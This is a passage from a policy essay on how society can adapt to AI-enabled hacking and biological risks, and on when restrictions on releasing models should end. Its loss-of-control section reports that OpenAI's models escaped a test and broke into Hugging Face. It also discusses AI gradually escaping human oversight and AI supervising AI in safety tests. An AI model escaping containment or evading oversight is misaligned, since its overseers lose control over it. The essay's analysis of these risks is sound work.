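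Amazon reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaw on 17 October, four days before the planned release. Some websites shut down or stopped accepting posts while they waited. The Internet Archive went offline after it came under attack, and its founder, Brewster Kahle, reported within a day that it was running again. Its staff had used Claude to write repairs for their older versions of PHP and had tested the repairs with simulated attacks run by AI models on their own computers.

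Mowshowitz thinks the outcome could have been far worse without that kind of emergency work, and compares the work to the preparations for Y2K. People at a conference the week before had predicted that AI would make the internet severely hostile within six to twelve months. Some advised preparing for power and water outages.

We can learn little about open weights from this episode, because researchers found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and would have done so even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. Amazon's date shows that somebody was attacking websites before the announcement, but not which tools they used. Once the repairs were public, an open model could have helped more people turn them into exploits, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. That is plausible, but it would take evidence from actual attacks to show that it happened.

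The PHP bug from October had been in the code for 14 years. Someone had noticed it in 2024, but people did not consider it important then. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks had already found during Glasswing that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack. Many software projects keep long lists of bugs they once judged too minor to fix, on the assumption that exploits would remain hard to build.

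### The Binance theft

At the end of October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The timing alone does not show that the spread of AI was to blame. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Futurism's November account of Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the takeover of an AI tool.

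The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The preparations may also have begun before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 only two months earlier. If Segal is right, the theft is a warning about giving AI systems access to valuable accounts, and is even weaker evidence about open weights than the PHP flaws are.

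North Korea would be a poor test case anyway, because it already employs skilled hackers. Cheap exploits should matter most to people who could not otherwise attack anyone.

### From "disaster" to "fine"

In April, several well-informed people had expected much worse if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Mowshowitz expected attackers to have previously unknown flaws in essentially all software, and said the result would be chaos.

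Nathan Lambert thought events had refuted these warnings, because more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He agreed that such a leak would have been bad and expected it would have led to more security incidents, but thought it would have accelerated existing trends without creating a new kind of danger.

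After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, though he admitted that he was nervous about it and had no special expertise in security. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry maintains software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not a catastrophe.

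Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. By the end of October, he saw mostly harder work at the companies. He cited reports that emergency security teams were under strain, and took this as a sign that the system was working. He also noted that the Firefox exploit would harm somebody only if several other things went right for the attacker. The cryptocurrency industry has had so many large thefts that the Binance theft is weak evidence about society in general.

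His argument is strong against the most dramatic April warnings, at least if they meant that disaster would follow within weeks, but weaker against more careful ones. Chmura had predicted in April that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would probably increase over the following months. In June, Epoch AI had written that if such abilities became widely available, developers would probably have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. The Firefox experiment and the rush to repair PHP both fit that forecast.

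Some harm would also be hard to see. Joshua Saxe argued over the summer, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that the bigger change was criminals' ability to run a capable model with no company watching. He thinks no single task limits most criminal groups. They could use such a model for many parts of their work, and one person could supervise several AI agents during a break-in. If he is right, ordinary thefts and ransomware attacks would gradually become more common. Victims often take months to discover these and seldom learn which software the attacker used.

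### What would have happened otherwise

Lambert's claim about an open release in April rests on evidence from an open release in August. Between the two, Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws and every software company heard the warning, so some of the easiest targets were presumably gone by the time GLM-5.3 reached attackers. A quiet September could therefore mean either that Mythos Preview was never as dangerous as people feared or that the restriction worked.

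Supporters of restriction have the same problem when they credit Glasswing with preventing a disaster. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview and scored about the same on some hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed. Lambert could cite this as support for his view. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could still act against misuse, and it was weaker than the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing's members had.

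The preparations might have happened without the restriction. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, alarmed companies would have started repairing their software at once, and curl's maintainers or a hospital's technicians could have used the model without waiting for an invitation. But attackers would have started the same day. Since an exploit could take a day or two to build and a repair could take weeks to reach everyone, the attackers would probably have been ahead for a while. The damage in that time would have depended on how many capable criminals were ready to use such a model, which nobody has measured.

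Researchers could settle part of the question by running GLM-5.3 against important programs as they stood on 7 April and again as they stood on 28 August, with the same budget and time limit and no access to later repairs. The difference in how often the model broke in would give an estimate of how much safer the software itself became during those 143 days. Running it against the versions that hospitals and power companies were using in August would show how much of that improvement had reached them.

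Such a test would still not separate the effect of Mythos Preview from the effects of the money, the other AI models and the repairs made in any normal summer. To separate them, researchers would need to know which flaws Glasswing's members could have found with the models already on sale. They could run an older model on the same code with the same budget and count how many of the 10,000 flaws it finds.

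## Which dangers resilience can absorb

A common argument for restricting strong models is that whoever has the best one can protect everyone from people with weaker ones, and Project Glasswing put this into practice. If the argument held for every danger, a lead of a few months would be enough. It largely holds for software that one company can update remotely, but much less for a hospital's old equipment or a virus. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, there may be no stronger system to counter it.

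### When the stronger model wins

Toner gives two examples of the argument. Defenders with GPT-6 could stop hackers with GPT-5, and scientists with Claude 5 could develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. The hacking example is more plausible, because defenders can search the same code before hackers do.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) draws on an earlier analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers benefit if total investment is low and defenders benefit if it is high. Attackers can use any flaw that defenders have missed, but a program has a limited number of flaws, so defenders who invest enough can leave few to exploit.

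A simple formula reproduces this result. If a program has N flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find and repair a share d, the number that attackers can use is

U = N × a × (1 − d).

Suppose the program has 100 flaws, both sides search it independently with the same model, and defenders repair every flaw they find. If each search finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have nine they can use. That number rises to 25 at 50%, then falls to nine at 90% and about one at 99%. Better models therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. A head start helps defenders at every stage. If the attackers' model finds half of the flaws, they can use 45 when defenders have already repaired 10% of the flaws, but only five when defenders have repaired 90%.

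Real programs keep changing, and Murphy and Stone point out that even a repair can introduce a new flaw. More importantly, d should count only repairs that users have installed. Suppose it takes 30 days to find a flaw, 20 to repair it and 300 for nearly everyone to install the repair. A model that found the flaw instantly would cut the total from 350 days to 320.

Better models help even less when a defence depends on factories, public approval or changes in millions of people's behaviour. Pilz and colleagues note that rich defenders can make up for a small lead in quality by running more copies of a model. More copies help with detecting intruders or searching code, but they don't help a factory make masks if it has no material.

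Defenders also need access to the stronger model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) examines differential access, which means giving defenders better AI than the public has. It warns that this could exclude researchers outside institutions, who have made important discoveries, and that favouring certain companies could raise antitrust problems. Some governments may also see a strategic advantage in tolerating certain attacks.

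### Software that takes days, months or decades to repair

Browsers are close to the ideal case for resilience. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla owns the code and updates its users' browsers automatically. Even *Superintelligence Strategy*, which doubts that infrastructure can ever be defended well enough, accepts that frequent updates make Chrome more resilient. GLM-5.3 later succeeded against Firefox, so browser makers have to keep fixing flaws after the buffer ends, but they can respond within days.

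Other companies that repair their own code can work quickly. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Because they didn't need the restricted model, some adaptation can begin before a developer lets anyone else use its strongest system.

Flaws in components that volunteers maintain take much longer to repair. Companies build these components into thousands of products, often without paying the people who maintain them. Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that its models have found in open-source software on a public dashboard. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, repaired 629, or about 12% of those reported. By then, GLM-5.3 had been free to download for more than two months.

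This percentage probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic can miss a repair that nobody announced, many of the reports were recent, and some of those it sent without an outside check may be false alarms. But even if all 629 repairs came in the seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers working at that rate would need more than four years to deal with the remaining reports.

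In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Reports also wait in a queue before they reach the maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible findings by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, so the models' accuracy was not the main problem. Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. An even better model for finding flaws would make both queues longer, unless it could also do more of the checking and repair.

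The software industry's disclosure customs use up much of a short buffer. Researchers normally wait 90 days after discovering a flaw to publish it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. If a Glasswing member had found a flaw on the programme's first day and the maintainer had taken the full 90 days to fix it, users would have had 53 days to install the fix before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If the member had found it 60 days into the programme and the maintainer had taken just as long, the fix would have arrived a week after GLM-5.3 was published.

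Many organisations would not have installed a security update in time anyway. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity during the previous year. Murphy and Stone call such organisations "trailing-edge" and argue that neglecting security was fairly rational for them while skilled attackers were scarce.

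A policy of installing updates within two weeks also used to offer more protection. Murphy and Stone cite 2017 research in which turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. A business that followed this policy could therefore often stay ahead of an attacker who started work when the fix came out, but it can't stay ahead of one who needs 48 hours. Companies tend to spend much more on security after an attack, so many may start adapting only when the buffer has ended.

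Old industrial equipment is the slowest to repair. In its 2015 guide to securing industrial control systems, the American standards agency NIST put the typical lifetime of their components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for ordinary office computers. If a water company can repair a controller only by replacing it, and replaces a tenth of its controllers each year, a six-month buffer gives it time to repair 5% of them.

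The company can still protect itself without repairing the controllers. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as dividing a network into sections, so that an intruder in the billing office can't reach the pumps, and keeping offline backups from which engineers can rebuild the system without paying a ransom. Some of these measures take weeks. The adaptation time for industrial equipment therefore depends on the aim. A well-run company might need less than a year to make a break-in survivable, even if making the equipment hard to break into could take a decade.

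### How much AI helps a novice make a pathogen

Biological threats are harder to absorb, partly because nobody knows how close they are. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The latest Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, reports that models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some biochemical tests by July 2026 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It adds that people can consistently get around the safeguards on such models.

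An AI model can answer questions well without being much help to someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Some participants could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

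The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Models have also improved a great deal since then, and a terrorist group might recruit someone with laboratory experience who has the manual skill but needs advice.

If the buffer for known pathogens began with OpenAI's warning in early 2025, governments have had nearly two years to prepare. That is longer than the measured lag of open models, and long enough to build some defences.

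### Screening orders for DNA

Most people who want a particular piece of DNA order it from a company that makes it chemically. Screening software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and the company may also check who the customer is. This defence is cheap because it adds just a computer search, and occasionally a human review, to each order. It works regardless of which AI model advised the customer.

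The main gap in screening is coverage. If nine companies refuse a customer, a tenth that doesn't screen can still fill the order, much as one publisher is enough to spread a model. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make short pieces of DNA themselves, without going through a seller. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want screening to become global and to reach further up the supply chain.

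AI has created a second gap. Older screening tools look for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks quite different while its shape, and possibly its function, stays the same. In October 2023, Microsoft researchers Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz began testing whether such designs could get past the tools. They and their colleagues used openly available software to produce tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern, and found that the tools missed many of them.

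They told the makers of the screening tools and otherwise kept the problem confidential, as security researchers do with software flaws. The makers then improved their tools. The group published a first account in December 2024 and a full one in the journal *Science* in October 2025, by which time the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work.

| Date | Event | Time since the work began |
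|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Researchers begin testing the weakness in private | 0 months |
| Before December 2024 | Toolmakers develop improvements | Less than 14 months |
| December 2024 | First public account | 14 months |
| October 2025 | Full study in *Science* | 24 months |

This is a good example of adaptation that was completed within a buffer. A few toolmakers could fix the problem for their many customers, as a browser company can for its users. But the buffer depended entirely on the weakness staying secret. Anyone could already download the design software, so a malicious biologist could have discovered the weakness during those 14 months.

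The defence is also incomplete. If each of 20 variants had an independent 3% chance of getting through, an attacker who ordered all of them would have a 46% chance of getting at least one. But the 19 or so refusals might lead the police to the attacker, who also wouldn't know whether the successful variant worked. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so they relied on computer predictions to judge which variants were dangerous.

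### Detection, masks and vaccines

If someone makes and releases a pathogen, the first task is to detect it. Many cities already test sewage for known viruses. Laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a virus nobody was looking for, but this costs more and few places do it routinely. A city can set up sampling in months, but a national network also needs laboratories, trained staff and agreement about who has to act on an unusual result.

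Earlier detection is valuable because infections multiply. If they double every three days, an outbreak found a week earlier will have infected about a fifth as many people. That advantage disappears if officials spend the week arguing about whether the signal is real.

Respirators, which are tight-fitting masks that filter the air, work against any airborne pathogen, so a government can buy them before it knows which one it will face. At an assumed $40 each, reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers would cost $400 million. Factories could probably supply them within a year or two if nobody else was ordering at the same time.

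Few governments buy enough masks between pandemics. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the American national stockpile had about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic might require. Governments also have to replace stockpiled masks regularly, and the masks protect only people who receive them and wear them properly.

Vaccines take the longest. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December, almost eleven months later. That was extraordinarily fast, but most people still had to wait well into the next year for a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international foundation, wants to cut the time to 100 days. But an unchecked infection whose cases doubled every three days could in theory spread from one person to the whole world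 in that time. Masks, quarantines and testing have to slow the spread until a vaccine is available.

Known pathogens are easier to prepare for than new ones. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, so the remaining adaptation time for smallpox is mostly the time needed to distribute it. Governments cannot stockpile a vaccine against a virus that nobody has designed yet. They can invest in factories and in research on whole families of viruses, but that takes years and may fail.

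Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This supports restricting AI's biological abilities for longer than its hacking abilities, though not necessarily forever. Good masks, clean indoor air and near-universal screening would make many attacks less likely to succeed, even if cures were still slow to arrive.

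### Faked images and voices, where no buffer remains

Software that clones voices or creates fake sexual images is already in the diffused tier, so society has to adapt while the harm is happening. Banks, for example, can require a second check before a large transfer. One of Glasswing's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

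Developers know how to label AI-generated images and filter abusive material out of training data. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, the main obstacle is getting companies to agree on standards and use them. Labels and watermarks can also be removed, so they help more against careless users than against determined criminals. A stricter rule for future models could prevent fakes more convincing than today's, but it would not take existing tools away from anyone.

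### Why loss of control is different

Toner exempts AI takeover from her argument because people have no experience of anything like it. The idea of a buffer also fits this danger poorly, because a system that resists its developer's control could do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's models did this on a small scale when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

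The stronger-defender argument fails here too. If the dangerous system is the most capable one in the world, defenders have to rely on weaker systems, humans, or copies of it that may have the same fault. People can normally adapt after an attack because they still run the hospitals, courts and factories they need to recover, but after a complete loss of control they would no longer run them.

Bernardi and colleagues nevertheless include loss of control among their examples of adaptation. They imagine it happening gradually, without anyone intending harm. AI systems make better decisions than people on average, so companies give them seats on the board, governments let them write policy and armies let them command. The systems' work becomes too complicated for people to check, so institutions use other AI systems to audit it. Eventually AI makes many of the most important decisions without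 effective human supervision.

To avoid this, regulators could forbid automation in some important jobs until developers prove the AI trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. As a defence, laws could require a person to approve the gravest decisions. The paper cites a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. It also suggests rigorous audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, a government agency could remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions. Institutions could also share reports of failures so that they can find patterns none could see alone.

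These proposals are sensible if the problem develops gradually and people can still notice that something is wrong and switch the systems off. They are much weaker against a system that hides its intentions or prevents its own removal. The proposals themselves warn that some harms may become permanent if nobody stops them early.

This gradual process may already have begun inside AI companies. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests, which makes it harder for staff to tell whether the supervision works. A rule requiring human approval offers little protection if the human sees only another model's summary.

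### Measures that few people have tested

Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Many of the report's examples come from older dangers, so a hospital can know that offline backups help against ordinary ransomware but not how quickly it could recover if AI agents attacked fifty hospitals at once.

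Weaknesses in one system can also delay recovery in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. The adaptation time measured for one power company or hospital may therefore underestimate how long a city that depends on both needs to adapt.

In 2026, the Singapore Consensus made societal resilience one of its four main research areas, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control. Its contributors had concluded from the growing number of incidents that preventing harm was not enough. They also write that people get better at handling disruptions through practice but have few chances to practise. They recommend treating the months after Mythos as preparation for later, more capable hacking tools.

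Little money has gone to this so far. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million for projects to protect society, in grants of up to £200,000 each. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, about 17,000 times the size of that fund.

The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to technical work on resilience and other causes, so the total doesn't show how much will go to resilience. OpenAI committed another $50 million to AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity, and Anthropic committed $10 million to research and policy ideas about AI's effects on the economy. These commitments may be worthwhile, but they won't secure a water company's computers. The American agency DARPA is funding work closer to that through TRACTOR, a project that aims to translate old C programs into Rust,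 a language that prevents many common security flaws.

Private companies have little reason to pay for resilience because everyone shares the benefits. Bengio and colleagues mention several ways governments could change this, including tax credits and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before anyone has developed it. Unlike a research grant, a promise to buy ten million respirators could persuade a manufacturer to build a factory now.

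The table compares the dangers. The software buffers come from measured lags between closed and open models. Most of the adaptation times are rough estimates that assume governments and companies start promptly.

| Danger | Adaptation time | Likely buffer | What it implies for the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on browsers and other centrally updated software | Days to weeks | 4–7 months | A short head start for defenders is enough |
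| Attacks on volunteer-maintained components | Weeks for many single repairs, years for the backlog at the 2026 rate | 4–7 months | A longer delay helps only if maintainers get more support |
| Attacks on old industrial equipment | Months to limit the damage, 10 years or more to replace everything | 4–7 months, and perhaps none against a capable state | No realistic delay allows full repair, so operators should use it to make attacks survivable |
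| Voice-cloning fraud and faked images | Months to years | None | Restricting new models can't undo the spread |
| Novices making known pathogens | About a year to update screening tools, several years for wide coverage and stockpiles | Up to about two years from the first warning, now mostly over | Keep this ability restricted while the defences are incomplete |
| New engineered pathogens | About a year for a vaccine in a good case, unknown in a bad one | Probably under a year | The strongest case among misuse dangers for long restriction |
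| Loss of control of a leading AI system | Unknown | None, because the harm can start in the restricted tier | Restricting public access is not enough, and limits have to apply to the developers |

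## When the boundary should move and who decides

Browser makers can prepare for a new hacking ability in weeks, while hospitals and water companies may need years. A developer that waits for all of them will probably see a competitor publish an equivalent model first. Companies and governments can lift a restriction after a fixed delay, when defences reach a set standard, or when an equivalent is already public, or they can keep it permanently.

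### What each rule encourages

A fixed delay is the easiest rule to check. Defenders know their deadline, and developers can plan their products around it. But the delay ends on schedule even if nobody has prepared. The starting point also matters. If a six-month delay starts when training ends, a company could keep its model secret for six months, then announce and publish it on the same day. Starting the delay at the announcement gives developers a reason to warn people early.

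A defence standard fits Toner's argument better, because she wants people to use the time to adapt. A government might keep restrictions on a model with a certain hacking ability until 90% of hospitals can restore their computers from backups within two days. Companies that want the model released would then have a reason to help the hospitals.

The standard is hard to set. If it had required maintainers to repair 90% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 2 November 2026, they would have needed almost four more years at the rate of the previous seven months. A company that sells exclusive access to a restricted model might also be content with a standard that nobody reaches.

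The argument for lifting the restriction on a capability once an equivalent is public rests on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. When attackers can download a model that is just as good, the restriction mostly hinders defenders. But this rule lets the least cautious developer decide when everyone's restrictions end. If ten companies hold a model back and an eleventh publishes an equivalent, the other ten may release theirs, even though hospitals, for example, are no better protected than before.

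Companies can also disagree about what counts as equivalent. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* points out that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those scores don't show that R1 was as dangerous in biology, but a company that wanted to relax its safeguards could have cited them. GLM-5.3 poses the same problem in hacking, since it nearly matched Mythos at building exploits but not at carrying out long attacks. A careful version of the rule would have allowed the release of only the exploit-building ability.

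Permanent restriction suits dangers that no likely defence can absorb, such as some engineered pathogens. As the capability gets cheaper, the authorities have to keep lowering compute limits or monitor more people. If somebody publishes an equivalent anyway, the restriction keeps it only from people who obey the rule.

### An ability first seen in January

Suppose a leading developer announces a new hacking ability in January. Defenders start preparing at once and need nine months, so they are ready in October. Open models lag by six months, so another company releases an open model with the same ability in July unless a rule prevents it. The table shows when the public gets the ability and how long defenders remain unprepared after that.

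| Rule | If only the leader follows it | If every developer follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | April, 6 months unprepared | April, 6 months unprepared |
| Twelve-month delay | July, 3 months unprepared | The next January, fully prepared |
| Defence standard | July, 3 months unprepared | October, fully prepared |
| Equivalent already public | July, 3 months unprepared | Never, because nobody may publish first |
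| Never | July, 3 months unprepared | Never |

If another company is going to publish in July, the leader's choice of rule makes little difference, because waiting past July wouldn't help, although publishing earlier could make things worse. The leader can still help defenders finish sooner by letting them use the restricted model. If that cut their preparation from nine months to seven, they would be unprepared for only one month after July. A reliable forecast the previous October would have let them start then and finish in July.

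The rules differ much more when they bind everyone. The twelve-month delay keeps the ability from the public three months longer than necessary. If preparation took fifteen months, the same delay would end three months too soon. The defence standard would adjust to either preparation time. The rule about public equivalents allows a release only if some developer breaks it, because no equivalent would become public if every developer obeyed.

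### What companies have promised

Z.ai announced its fixed two-week hold on GLM-5.3 in advance, so everyone had a rough date to work to. Firefox's developers could have shipped two of their weekly updates in that time, but a defender who needs nine months would have had only about 5% of the time required. The hold still set a useful precedent, since a company that has delayed once for safety testing will find it harder to say that delay is impossible.

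American and British developers have tended to tie changes in their restrictions to conditions instead of dates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

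Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In return, the company promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer, saying that the company's use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 clauses are better evidence of what they were thinking than of what they will do.

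Such clauses are understandable, because a company that keeps expensive safeguards after everyone else has dropped them loses customers and may protect nobody. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the other developer slows this weakening but doesn't stop it. If one company needs to be only slightly stricter than a second, and the second only slightly stricter than a third, a careless decision by the third can lead all three to loosen their safeguards.

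It is also often unclear who inside a company decides. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't specify who has a veto. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. When a company revises its framework without listing and explaining the changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or given in to competition.

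### When the law has to change its thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Act sets no timetable, and the threshold has not changed. In California, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

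Neither law settles whether the threshold should go up or down. A regulator who wants to watch the few strongest models has to raise it as training runs grow, while one who wants to keep watching a fixed capability has to lower it as algorithms improve. Budgets grow and algorithms improve at the same time, so the same year's progress could lead these regulators to move the threshold in opposite directions.

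### Why slowing the leader may not buy time

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months.

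The same comparison shows why a delay at the frontier may not help defenders. The adaptation buffer depends on the distance between the leader and the followers. If B is the buffer before a delay, d is the length of the delay and c is the share of it that the followers also suffer, the new buffer is

B − (1 − c) × d.

If the followers work independently, c is 0, and a six-week delay shortens a six-month buffer to about four and a half months. If they depend entirely on copying the leader, c is 1, and the buffer is still six months but everything happens six weeks later. The extra six weeks help defenders who are already at work, but not those who wait to see the model before they begin. The buffer does not grow at any value of c between 0 and 1.

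The real value of c is unknown. Amodei believes that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, which would make them partly dependent on it. But Z.ai's progress in post-training suggests that followers can also make considerable progress on their own. To lengthen the buffer, governments and companies would have to slow the followers more than the leader, for example by restricting chips or blocking distillation. Better security can also help by closing one route by which a model becomes public early, so Anthropic's use of the six weeks may matter more than the time itself.

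The delay may hardly change the pace. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week's delay would barely change the buffer.

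Amodei also proposes a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. This fixed delay would apply within the restricted tier, to the developer's own researchers. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

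Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks Amodei's plan is far too modest. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A report summarised by Fudan University also supports international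 coordination. It argues that a pause by a single laboratory would probably achieve little, and proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, under verification.

Amodei and Lifland agree that a government should be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. Amodei wants a clear administrative procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of assessing these risks is so immature, but he would still rather have a government make them than a company judging its own product.

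### The July dispute over open models

The question of who decides became a political fight in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3 came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that a year earlier the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models.

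The industry objected quickly. On 24 July, 77 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The letter on Microsoft's site argues that people will judge American leadership by whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem, not by one frontier model. Nvidia has an interest in open models because people need chips to run them.

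Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

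This is a strong objection to the particular ban officials were discussing. The ban would take a cheap model away from a hospital in Ohio but not from a ransomware gang abroad. Sanctions might do slightly more if they cut a developer's income or its access to chips, but they would not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Amodei would instead keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the reverse in biology, where someone with a strong enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defence takes years. He wants to settle such questions by testing models before release.

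Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies that propose them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who see a danger of regulatory capture. Exempting less capable models, as some recent industry proposals do, would spare start-ups and universities but not companies whose business is publishing models near the frontier.

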